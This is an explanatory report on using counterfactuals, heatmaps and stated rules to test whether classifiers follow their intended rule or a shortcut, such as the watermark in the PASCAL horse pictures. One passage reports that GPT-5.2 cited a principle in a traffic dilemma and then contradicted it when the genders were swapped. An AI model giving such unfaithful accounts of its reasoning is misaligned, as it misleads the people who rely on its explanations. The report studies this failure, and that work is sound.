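# Using counterfactuals and other explanations to test whether a machine learning model understands its task

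## Right answers for the wrong reasons

A classifier is a machine learning system that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. It might label a photograph "horse" or "no horse", or a patient's record "high risk" or "low risk". Some classifiers can do only one task, but general-purpose language models can also serve as classifiers if a user describes a case in words and asks for one of two answers. Either kind can give the right label for reasons unrelated to the task, and its test score may not show this. Researchers have therefore also examined explanations, such as an altered input that would have received a different label, a rule stated in words, or a map of the features that influenced the label. It is unclear how well such explanations can distinguish a model that understands its task from one that does not.

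### Why a good score is not enough

Modern classifiers learn their rules from examples instead of having developers write them. Developers collect examples, give each the label they think is correct, and run a training procedure that adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs match most of those labels. Before training, they set aside some examples, normally at random, as a test set. They usually measure success by accuracy, the share of these unseen examples that the system labels correctly. This test is useful because a system that had only memorised its training examples would fail it.

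A test on held-out data cannot distinguish between two rules that agree on the kind of data the developers collected. The intended rule is the one that the people who set the task want the labels to follow, and the learned rule is the one that the model's labels actually follow across all possible inputs. The two can differ because of a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right label in the data but has no part in the intended rule. A random split puts the same shortcut into the training and test examples, so a classifier that relies on it scores well on both.

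In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, as a toy example. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. The network could have told them apart by at least three features: shape, number of white pixels, or position. It did well on new pictures from the same source. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, its performance fell to random guessing, so it had learned to use position. Most people would say it was meant to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position, and more pictures of the same kind would not have helped.

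Real data contain shortcuts that nobody planted. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on chest X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on those from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the detector could guess fairly well from the hospital alone. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a study in which a classifier detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of speech recordings.

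### The watermark on the horse pictures

The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs that research groups used to compare their image classifiers. The organisers collected the pictures automatically from Flickr. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the horse pictures very often carried a photographer's copyright mark.

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on this collection. A Fisher vector classifier is an older technique that turns the local textures and edges of a picture into a long list of numbers and classifies the picture by a weighted sum of them. On "horse", the network scored 81.60 and the Fisher vector classifier 80.45 in average precision, a score out of 100 for how reliably a system ranks pictures with a horse above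 pictures without one. (Over all twenty categories the gap was much wider, 72.12 against 59.99.) The researchers then computed heatmaps, which colour each region of a picture by its contribution to the label. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse, while almost all the colour in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was on the copyright mark in the bottom left corner.

Many of the same researchers followed this up with edited pictures in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). When they erased the mark from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse. They also pasted the mark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the classifier detected a horse there. Erasing the mark left the neural network's output virtually unchanged. They show edits to only a few pictures, but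 the Fisher vector classifier's average heatmap over the whole category was bright in the same corner, so it relied on the mark across the category.

The mark appeared on only about a fifth of the horse pictures, so it cannot by itself explain a score of 80. Many of the other pictures came from show-jumping events, and there the classifier responded to hurdles and other surroundings. In some pictures it did respond to the horse and rider. The classifier thus relied on a mix of relevant and irrelevant cues, which the benchmark score did not reveal. Lapuschkin and colleagues estimated that the marks had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

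Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the years around 1900 but was picking up cues from the people watching it. *UNMASK* (2026) states formally that a trained model may rely on some of the shortcuts available in its data and not on others, so someone has to examine the model as well as search the data for suspicious patterns. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the neural network did better than the Fisher vector classifier partly because it had already been trained on ImageNet, a far larger and more varied collection with categories such as "zebra" and "sorrel". The network still used the artificial padding at the edges of pictures as a sign of aeroplanes.

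### What "understanding the task" means

For the purposes of this test, a model understands its task if its labels follow the intended rule and continue to follow it when someone changes the relevant and irrelevant features separately. Removing only the horse from a picture should change the label, while removing only the watermark should not. The changes must be separate because the watermark appeared only with horses in the original data, so a classifier that responded to the watermark would often have agreed with one that responded to the horse on those pictures.

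This definition concerns behaviour and leaves aside whether the system is conscious. In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) argue that much of the disagreement over machine understanding comes from confusing the two. They imagine a chatbot that excels on every possible test yet seems to have no inner experience, and ask whether it understands. They argue that people who answer yes have in mind functional understanding, which means performing a task at least as well as a human expert, while people who answer no have in mind conscious understanding, which also requires subjective experience.

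The working sense of understanding is functional, but it requires something that expert-level performance on a benchmark does not guarantee, as the horse pictures show. Goldstein and Stanovsky answer that a system relying on an accidental correlation would fail on some input where the correlation breaks down, so it could not excel on every possible test. That settles the matter in the thought experiment, but real testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and they have to guess which ones would reveal a hidden shortcut. Explanations can improve the guess. If a heatmap has a bright corner, for example, a researcher has a reason to erase what is in the corner and run the classifier again.

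The definition also depends on human judgement. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the intended rule for a complex problem is usually impossible to write down in full, which is why people use machine learning. The true label of an input is the one the intended rule gives it, so human annotators may have to decide it case by case.

### The kinds of explanation

In their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) classify explanations by scope and timing. A local explanation covers a single decision, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour in general. Developers can build explanations into the model from the start or derive them after training. Most methods derive them after training, and Mumuni and Mumuni warn that these explanations may not reflect how the model actually made its decision.

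A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input, usually as close to the original as possible, that the model would label differently. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an algorithm that finds one by swapping words in a film review and rerunning the classifier after each swap, until changing "terrible" to "great" flips the label. Chemists use the same idea on molecules. Chemistry World's *Understanding machine learning predictions by exploring the road not travelled* describes a molecule that was predicted to cross into the brain. Altering one nitrogen-containing group reversed the prediction, which implied that the prediction had depended on that group.

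A language model can also write a counterfactual for its own decision. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that rated a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. When asked what would have had to be different, the model responds that it would have predicted low risk at 110. Unlike the algorithm's counterfactual, which has already been checked by running the classifier on the altered review, this claim is untested. It may turn out to be false when someone submits the altered record in a fresh conversation.

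Rules and definitions stated in words apply to more than one input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 was given a traffic dilemma with equal numbers of people at risk on either side. The model wrote that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. If that is the model's rule, it should also choose not to take active measures in every other dilemma with equal numbers, and researchers can check whether it does.

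A feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to the label. The heatmaps of the horse pictures are attributions with one score per pixel, and the scores are meant to add up to the classifier's output for the picture. For text, the parts are words or phrases. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls text attributions "highlight explanations" and gives the example of a fact-checking verdict whose most important words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA".

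### Three questions that are easy to confuse

To test whether a model understands its task, researchers compare its labels with the true labels, preferably on inputs where the intended rule and a likely shortcut give different answers.

A model predicts itself correctly when its forecast of its own answer matches the answer it later gives, whether or not that answer matches the true label. For example, if the language model forecasts "low risk" for a blood pressure of 110 and then answers "low risk", its forecast is correct even if a cardiologist would call the answer wrong.

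The mechanism that produces the labels is whatever happens inside the system between input and output. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The company found that the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time and triggered a feature for largeness.

Whether a model understands its task, whether it can predict its own behavior, and whether it knows the mechanism behind that behavior are separate questions. Suppose the Fisher vector classifier could report that it labels a picture "horse" when it detects a copyright mark. It would predict its own labels on the marked pictures very well, but it would understand horses no better than before. Another model might sort patients correctly but misstate its own threshold. A model can also predict its own behavior without knowing the mechanism.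 *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes the simplest way to do this, in which the model internally works out the response it would give and then reads the requested property off that response. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between predicting one's outputs and being aware of the processing behind them.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on internal mechanisms, describes the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a language model, with suitable prompting or training, can draw on internal variables that an outsider could not reliably recover from its behaviour. If so, a model's predictions about itself could reflect its internal mechanisms, and its account of itself would be more informative than an outsider's guess. The evidence in the review is mixed. In one study it covers, models predicted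 their own sampling temperature (a setting for how random their output is) no better than they predicted other models'.

### Faithful and merely convincing explanations

To show whether a model is right for the wrong reasons, an explanation must be faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the model's output, whether or not it sounds sensible. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either quality without the other. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, because the judge acts on grounds that played no part in the prediction.

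A correct argument for a label is not necessarily a faithful explanation of why a model chose it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), drawing on the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, notes that a good argument for an answer exists independently of how any model arrived at it. For example, "it has a mane and hooves" is an excellent reason to call a picture "horse", but it would have been a false account of the Fisher vector classifier's decision on a watermarked picture. The faithful account, "there is a copyright mark in the corner", sounds absurd, but it is the useful one for testing understanding. A method that always produced sensible reasons would hide the classifiers that the test is meant to catch.

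It can be hard to tell from a single answer whether a model is following the principle it cites. Mayne, Kang and colleagues describe a traffic dilemma in which going straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were exchanged, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. The principle is respectable in moral philosophy, and the first answer alone gave no reason to doubt that the model was following it, but the second answer showed that it was not.

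That check compared the explanation with the model's further behaviour, and most checks of faithfulness are similarly indirect. According to Sun, this is because nobody can directly observe a language model's decision process, so each test measures a stand-in for faithfulness and relies on its own assumptions. Different tests can therefore lead to different conclusions about how faithful a model's explanations are.

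## What a changed label can show about understanding

Erasing a copyright mark revealed something about the Fisher vector classifier that its benchmark score had hidden. The case for using such edits as a test of understanding draws on the philosophy of science. Applied to classifiers, it has three steps:

1. To understand something is to grasp what depends on what.
2. Someone with that grasp can answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?", so correct answers are evidence of it.
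3. A counterfactual for a classification is an answer to such a question.

### Understanding as an ability to answer questions

*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) treats understanding as an ability that comes in degrees, whereas many philosophers have treated it as a state of mind. On this account, an agent understands a phenomenon to the extent that it has the relevant information, can explain the phenomenon, and can work out how the phenomenon would behave in other circumstances.

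Barman and colleagues propose a kind of question for each part. What-questions ask for facts, such as the charge of the electron. Why-questions ask for explanations, such as why hedgehogs and bears both hibernate. What-if questions, an idea they take from the philosopher James Woodward, ask what would happen if something were different, such as how a weight on a spring would swing if the spring were stiffer or broke. They rank what-if questions highest because answering them requires a good explanation and knowledge of where it applies. They keep the easier questions so that an agent that knows the facts but cannot reason about alternatives still gets some credit.

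The what-if questions that matter depend on what the understanding is for. De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, point out that a taxi driver may understand a car well enough to drive it but not well enough to repair it. They too would assess understanding by what-if questions, with different questions for people who operate a device, design it or find new uses for it. By the same reasoning, a classifier of knee X-rays need not model why cartilage wears away, but its label should change when the joint looks different in a way that matters.

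*Towards Ideal Understanding* (Hubert and Malfatti, 2023) argues that grasping is not a reasonable condition even for ideal understanding. This matters little for the practical proposal, because a tester can drop the word "grasp" and still measure how many what-if questions an agent answers correctly.

In practice, answers to what-if questions can also be hard to mark. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. These questions have no single right answer, so the researchers used a program to split each response into claims and causal links. They scored the links, scored the whole answer against a list of requirements written for that question, and averaged the two. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, got 64.62 out of 100, and the researchers concluded that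 fluent stories often conceal weak causal steps. However, another language model did the marking, and the score for links measures whether the response clearly supports each link, not whether the link would hold in the world.

It is much easier to test a counterfactual about a classifier than one about history, such as what would have happened without smartphones, because anyone with access to the classifier can change a picture and run the classifier again.

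### Whose question does a counterfactual answer?

Counterfactuals support only qualified conclusions about a model's understanding, because they explain its prediction rather than the thing predicted. Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) stress this distinction in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, noting that the two generally follow different rules. For example, arthritis changes how a knee looks on an X-ray, but the model's label is always an effect of the image.

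A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change in a picture of a knee for the model to label it "healthy", which may differ from what would have to change for the knee to be healthy. If a classifier relies only on a hospital's tag in the corner of the picture, the correct explanation is that the tag would have to be missing, and this shows that the classifier does not understand its task.

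What a counterfactual shows also depends on how it was produced. When a search algorithm finds it, the classifier only labels each picture the algorithm tries, so the explanation does not show that the classifier understands its task. When a language model writes its own counterfactual, a correct one shows only that the model can predict its own output. In both cases, the tester still has to compare the new label with the true one.

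### Teaching as a test

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, propose a different test. Following the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, they credit a machine with understanding if it can recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact calculation and use them in a new context. They also credit it with understanding if it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. They argue that even an oracle that correctly predicted every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction would leave scientists dissatisfied, because scientists would want to understand how it made its predictions.

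The second condition leads to a test with three participants. A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee cannot tell whose explanations are better across various contexts, Krenn and colleagues conclude that the teacher understands the theory. They concede that some cases will not allow a clear judgement.

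Barman and colleagues, including de Regt, raise three objections. A teacher who understands the theory may have a student who learns badly. A teacher and student who are both confused may give equally bad explanations, which the referee could not tell apart. And the result may vary with the referee, because the test does not specify which contexts count. The objection about bad students seems the weakest, since Krenn and colleagues offer successful teaching only as a sufficient condition for understanding, so a teacher who fails may still understand. The objection about shared confusion is more serious, because in that case the teacher passes without understanding anything.

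Barman and colleagues would replace the referee with exams for both the student and the teacher. The student takes one exam before the lessons and another afterwards, on the same material but with different questions, and the gain in score measures how much the teacher conveyed. The teacher takes a separate exam. For the wider benchmark, they want experts in each field to write varied questions and keep the answers off the internet. In November 2025, the podcast Brain Inspired described de Regt and colleagues as having begun to work on whether such a benchmark is possible.

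An image classifier outputs only a label, so it cannot teach or explain anything. Of these proposals, only the what-if questions can be used to test it, and the tester must pose them as edited pictures.

### Could a system pass without understanding?

Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, objects that the same behaviour can come from understanding or from something else. In his example, two people get identical results on the bar exam, but only one knows the law, because the other memorised the answers. Roitblat adds that a machine or a schoolchild could follow the usual procedure for adding long numbers, and always get the right sum, without understanding the procedure.

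The two cases call for different replies. New questions would expose the lawyer who memorised the answers, and Roitblat's own evidence against language models comes from such a question. Roitblat asked the ChatGPT of the time whether a kilogram of feathers or a pound of lead weighs more. It answered that they weigh the same, which is the right answer to the familiar riddle, with a pound of each, but not to the altered one. A web search gave 4,750 results for the familiar version and one for the altered version.

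The schoolchild would get every new sum right, because the procedure works for all of them. The disagreement here is about what understanding is. Barman and colleagues see no reason why a different mechanism could not also produce understanding, and reply that teachers judge human understanding by exams and exercises, without inspecting anyone's brain. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, go further and define understanding by performance. They appeal to philosophical pragmatism, which holds that two concepts with the same practical consequences are the same concept.

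This will not convince people who think understanding requires more than performance, and no test of behaviour could. The working definition of understanding for a classifier concerns only its labels, so it does not depend on this dispute. In practice, the greater worry is a model that resembles the lawyer who memorised the answers, since a machine may pass a test in ways that its designers, thinking of human candidates, did not foresee.

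### Four possible outcomes of an edit

Suppose a tester takes an input that the model labels correctly, changes one thing about it and runs the model again. Suppose also that the tester knows the true label of the edited input, which can be hard to establish. If the task has only two labels, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Model's label changes | Model's label stays the same |
|---|---|---|
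| **True label changes** | Correct response. Evidence that the model uses a relevant feature. | Error. The model gives too little weight to a relevant feature. |
| **True label stays the same** | Error. The model responds to something irrelevant. Adversarial examples belong here. | Correct response. Evidence that the changed feature does not decide the label, at least for this input. |

The errors are the stronger evidence, because even one proves that the learned rule differs from the intended rule somewhere, although it does not show how often.

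A correct response to an edit can have more than one explanation. When the correct label and the model's label both change, the edit may have altered more than the tester intended. For example, painting a horse out of a photograph can blur the grass around it, and the classifier may have responded to the blur. When neither label changes, the model may still use the feature that was removed. Removing it may have lowered the model's score for "horse" without bringing it below the threshold, or another shortcut may have kept the label the same.

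A tester also needs edits from both rows of the table, because a classifier can respond correctly to either kind alone without having learned anything about horses. A classifier that answers "horse" to everything will respond correctly whenever someone edits an irrelevant part of a horse picture, because its label never changes. Testing only with edits that change the true label has a similar problem, since a classifier whose label flips at the slightest alteration will respond correctly to all of them.

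Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied image classifiers built to resist small irrelevant changes. They altered images so slightly that some of these classifiers were mathematically guaranteed to keep their labels, yet human labellers put the altered images in a different class. They found that defences against changing a label after an irrelevant edit made classifiers worse at changing it when an edit altered the correct answer. A developer who tests only with irrelevant edits could therefore mistake a loss of understanding for an improvement.

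### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed so that the model's label changes but the true label does not. Researchers first studied adversarial examples as a security problem, since an attacker can alter a picture in ways people do not notice and make a classifier mislabel it with high confidence. Counterfactual explanations also describe changes to an input that would change the output, but they are meant to help people understand a decision. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) quotes the example of a bank customer who is told that they were refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that £45,000 would have been enough.

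The attacker and the explainer have different purposes but solve the same mathematical problem. Both look for the changed input *x*′ that minimises *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the label the model gives to the original input *x*, and *d*(*x*, *x*′) is the distance between the two inputs. The true label does not appear in this problem, so it does not favour changes that matter over changes that do not.

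In simple cases the answers match exactly. Suppose a model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score *s*, and assigns a label based on whether *s* is above or below zero. If *w* is the list of weights, the smallest change that brings the score to zero is −(*s*/‖*w*‖²)*w*, where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. With weights of 3 and 4 and a score of 10, this change lowers the two features by 1.2 and 1.6. Any further step in the same direction changes the label.

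Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, proved that a standard method for finding counterfactual explanations gives the same solution as two well-known attack methods, with suitable settings. The proof covers models that behave like a weighted sum near the input. For other settings, they derived limits on how far apart the solutions can be, which are tighter when the original input is close to where the label changes.

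Even if counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples come from the same calculation, the first seem to explain a decision and the second seem to expose a fault. Browne and Swift think this is because of what the changed features mean to people. A loan applicant understands what a change in income means, but the brightness of one pixel means nothing to anyone. They cite research in which changing a single pixel was usually enough to make a classifier go wrong, as evidence against the suggestion that adversarial examples fail to explain only because they spread tiny changes over the whole picture.

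*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) uses the true label to distinguish the two. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, so a classifier of handwritten digits that is never wrong has none. It still has counterfactuals, because for any picture of a 3 there is some similar picture of a 9. Freiesleben also describes a loan applicant who gets the loan by claiming to have two more pets than she has. Everyone knows what a pet is, so this example suggests that meaningful features are not enough to separate explanations from attacks. Freiesleben's criterion seems better for sorting them, but Browne and Swift's point still matters to anyone who wants to learn from the result.

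Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, reserve the word "counterfactual" for edits that change the true label as well. Their example is a film review that praises "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy". Replacing "best" with "worst" and "most" with "least" would give a counterfactual, while replacing "best" with "finest" would give an adversarial example if the model's label changed. This definition is clear, but it would exclude the picture of the horse without its copyright mark, which was the most informative edit in that case. This report uses the word more broadly, so a counterfactual explanation can also be an adversarial example.

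A plain search for a photograph's nearest counterfactual mostly finds adversarial examples. Freiesleben argues that this happens because real photographs make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and photographs of different things are far apart. The nearest input with a different label therefore probably lies in a region where the classifier had no training examples and its labels are unreliable. The problem is less severe for tables of incomes and ages because they have fewer features, with simpler relations between them.

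An adversarial example made with faint noise proves that the model has not learned the intended rule, but it gives a person little idea of what rule the model did learn. If removing a visible mark wrongly changes the label, the error shows that the model was using the mark as a shortcut.

### An invented example with knee X-rays

The following numbers are invented. A hospital group collects 1,000 knee X-rays, 500 of arthritic joints and 500 of healthy ones. One of its hospitals specialises in arthritis and puts a small tag in the corner of its X-rays. The tag appears on 475 of the arthritic knees and 25 of the healthy ones.

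A rule that uses only the tag classifies 475 arthritic knees and 475 healthy knees correctly, so it scores 95%. It would score about the same on a random test set from the same collection.

Now a tester edits the 475 arthritic pictures that carry the tag. Removing the tag flips every one of the rule's labels to "healthy" and changes no true label, since the joints still look arthritic. These are errors of the kind in the bottom row of the table. The tester then goes back to the original pictures, edits each joint to look healthy and leaves the tag alone. Now every true label changes and none of the rule's labels do, which gives 475 errors of the kind in the top row. ("True label" here means the correct reading of the picture, since editing an X-ray cures nobody.)

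Real classifiers often mix relevant and irrelevant cues, as the horse pictures showed, so it is worth comparing this rule with three others. Assume that any rule that uses the joint reads it perfectly:

| The rule says "arthritis" if it finds | Score on the 1,000 originals | Correct after removing the tag | Correct after making the joint look healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| the tag | 95% | 0 of 475 | 0 of 475 |
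| the tag or a damaged joint | 97.5% | 475 of 475 | 0 of 475 |
| the tag and a damaged joint | 97.5% | 0 of 475 | 475 of 475 |
| a damaged joint | 100% | 475 of 475 | 475 of 475 |

The two mixed rules have the same score on the original pictures, and each passes every edit in one set. A tester who only removed tags would approve the rule that accepts either sign, although it would call any healthy knee arthritic if the picture came from the specialist hospital. Making both changes at once would not distinguish the rules, because all four would correctly switch to "healthy".

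Counterfactual explanations would also differ between these rules. For the rule that reads only the tag, the smallest change that flips the label is removing the tag. For the rule that accepts either sign, no single change flips the label, so the explanation would have to include both the tag and the joint. Both explanations include the tag, so a doctor could notice that it should not be there.

### How far a finite set of edits can reach

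The tester edited all 475 tagged arthritic pictures in the imaginary collection, but the hospital group would also want to know how well the classifier will do on future patients. If the tester draws edits at random, they can use probability theory to answer this.

If the model fails on a share *p* of all edits of some kind, and the tester draws *n* of them independently, the chance that the model passes all *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 5% and 60 edits, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so a model that fails this often would be unlikely to pass all 60. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the general limit, which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

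If a model passes all *n* edits, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on edits of that kind is below about 3/*n*. Sixty edits give a limit of 5%, and about 300 give a limit of 1%. The limit doesn't depend on the size of the population from which the tester draws.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham use a more general version of this calculation to decide whether an agent understands a subject. They define the subject by a set of questions and the probability of drawing each one. The agent must average a passing grade, such as 0.7 out of 1, and almost never give a ridiculous answer. If it gives no ridiculous answers to 1,000 questions, the upper limit on its rate of such answers is about 0.3%. If it gives three, the limit rises to about 0.94%. They suggest that 1,000 questions are often enough to estimate the average grade, and 10,000 to check for ridiculous answers. If a person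 had to judge every answer at $10 each, the larger test would cost $100,000.

The limit applies only to the kind of edit the tester sampled. Sixty successful tag removals are evidence about removing tags from pictures like those in the sample. They provide no assurance about edits to the joint, as the rule that accepts either sign shows, or about a change of scanner or a shortcut nobody has thought of. Testing more kinds of edit helps, but the tester must then allow for the chance that one of them passes by luck. To be 95% confident about ten kinds at once, with a limit of 5% on each, a tester would need a little over 100 edits of each kind, or more than 1,000 in total.

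The draws must also be independent, so 60 versions of one patient's knee provide much less evidence than images from 60 patients. Counterfactuals from a search are not independent random draws either, because the search keeps an edit only if it changes the model's label. Such a search can find a failure that affects one picture in 10,000, which a random sample of 60 would almost certainly miss. But the number of failures it finds does not show how common they are.

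Explanations could in principle let a test cover more questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out that a model that states the procedure behind its answer has in effect answered every other question to which the procedure applies. If the procedure covers half of the subject, the tester can check it once and sample questions only from the other half. This assumes that the model really used the procedure it stated and that it would apply the procedure reliably wherever it fits. Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that both assumptions are optimistic. The second failed for GPT-5.2, which abandoned its stated principle in the traffic dilemma.

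## Finding counterfactuals by searching the classifier

A tester who already suspects that the classifier relies on the tag in the corner of an X-ray can remove the tag and run the classifier again. When nobody suspects a particular feature, a program can try many changes to the image and report the ones that flip the label. The person reading the report may then notice that the label depends on a feature that should not matter.

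### The objective

Most search methods descend from a formula by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, which is also the origin of the example of the bank customer with an income of £30,000. Wachter and colleagues reverse the usual training procedure. They hold the model's internal weights fixed and adjust the input until the output matches a new target:

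min over *x*′, max over *λ*:  *λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

As before, *d*(*x*, *x*′) is the distance between the original input and the edited one, but *f* now stands for the classifier's numerical score before it is converted into a label. The squared term measures how far that score is from the target score *y*′, and *λ* sets how heavily missing the target counts against a solution. If *λ* is small, the best solution barely changes the input, so the program solves the problem, raises *λ* and solves it again until the score is close enough to the target. At each step it uses the gradient, the rate at which the score would change if each feature rose slightly.

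For the model with weights of 3 and 4 and a score of 10, suppose the target score is 0 and *d* is the sum of the squared changes. With *λ* at 0.01, the best edit lowers the two features by 0.24 and 0.32, and the score falls only to 8. With *λ* at 1, it lowers them by 1.15 and 1.54, and the score falls to 0.38. As *λ* grows further, the edit approaches reductions of 1.2 and 1.6, the smallest change that brings the score to zero.

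Wachter and colleagues recommend a different distance, which divides the absolute change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data and adds up the results. A given change then adds less to the distance if the feature varies widely. Adding absolute changes also tends to concentrate the edit in a few features, which makes it easier to read. In the same example, if both features have the same spread, the smallest edit that reaches zero lowers the second feature by 2.5 and leaves the first alone.

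They show why the choice of distance matters with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. The search looked for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. With plain squared distance, it assigned values such as 0.9 and −0.3 to race, which the data coded only as 0 for white or 1 for black. When they allowed only 0 or 1, the search lowered one student's grade average from 3.7 to −1.6. Grade averages have a much narrower range than exam scores, so even this absurd change counted as small. After they adjusted the distance for the spread of each feature, the search lowered the same student's grade average to 3.5 and exam score from 48 to 33.1.

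The edits for black students also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The same network scored the white students, but the edits for them did not change race. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a feature's absence from a counterfactual is not evidence that the classifier ignores it. A search for shortcuts can miss one because the smallest edit may change a different feature. Repeating the search from different random starting points can produce several counterfactuals for one input, and a shortcut missing from one may appear in another.

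### Why a search on photographs returns noise

The same search works badly on photographs, where the nearest counterfactual is usually an adversarial example. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 brightness values. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 in the classifier's score. Changing every value by 0.004, about one step on a normal screen, can then move the score by 6. Nobody would see the difference, and the new picture is only 1.6 away from the original in straight-line distance. Changing an object of 1,000 pixels by half the brightness range would move the picture 27 away. If a change of 6 is enough to flip the label, a search that minimises distance will return the invisible change.

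Wachter and colleagues recognised this problem. They wrote that a counterfactual must both be close to the original and come from a "possible world", and that researchers needed a better description of what real images look like before relying on the method for images.

One way to keep searching over pixels is to use a robust classifier, trained to resist small, meaningless changes. Small amounts of noise no longer flip its label, so the search has to make visible changes. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) used robust classifiers to expose unwanted behaviour caused by spurious features in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. But robust classifiers are less accurate than the best ordinary ones, so this method excludes many classifiers that people would want to test.

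### Letting a second network draw the edit

A generative model, which learns to produce new pictures resembling its training pictures, can keep the edit realistic even if the classifier is not robust. In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2020) trained one network to draw pictures and another to tell them from real ones. Their method takes a photograph and a requested change in the classifier's probability, such as from 10% to 30% "smiling", and returns a redrawn photograph. Repeated requests give a series that runs from one label to the other. Training requires the redrawn photograph to look real, the classifier's probability to move by the requested amount, and the reversed request to restore the original.

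Singla and colleagues tested whether the method could expose a shortcut by training one smile classifier on celebrity photographs in which all the smiling faces were male, and another on balanced photographs. They then used a separate classifier to check whether the edits also changed the apparent gender of the face. When the method removed smiles, apparent gender changed in 35% of faces for the biased classifier and 8% for the balanced one. When it added smiles, the figures were 12% and 7%, so a tester who only added smiles could have missed the shortcut.

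Diffusion models have since become a major approach because they produce such realistic images, according to *FiRe* (2026). A diffusion model learns to remove noise that its developers have added to real pictures, and by removing noise repeatedly it can turn pure noise into a new picture. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, steered this process with the gradients of the classifier they wanted to explain. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, extended the idea to classifiers with a thousand categories. Their procedure has four steps:

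1. Add noise to the original photograph up to the halfway point of the diffusion process, so that the rough layout survives and the detail does not.
2. Remove a little of the noise with the diffusion model.
3. Estimate what the finished picture would look like, and compute which changes to it would raise the classifier's probability for the target label.
4. Nudge the picture in that direction and back towards the original, then return to step 2 until the noise is gone.

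For ordinary classifiers this still produced almost invisible changes, because their gradients are noisy. Augustin and colleagues therefore added a robust classifier as a helper. The method follows the helper's gradient if it is within 30 degrees of the tested classifier's gradient. Otherwise, it uses the direction 30 degrees from the tested classifier's gradient, toward the helper's. A step of length 1 in that direction moves 0.87 along the tested classifier's gradient and 0.5 at right angles to it, in a direction set by the helper, so a small enough step still raises the tested classifier's probability for the target label.

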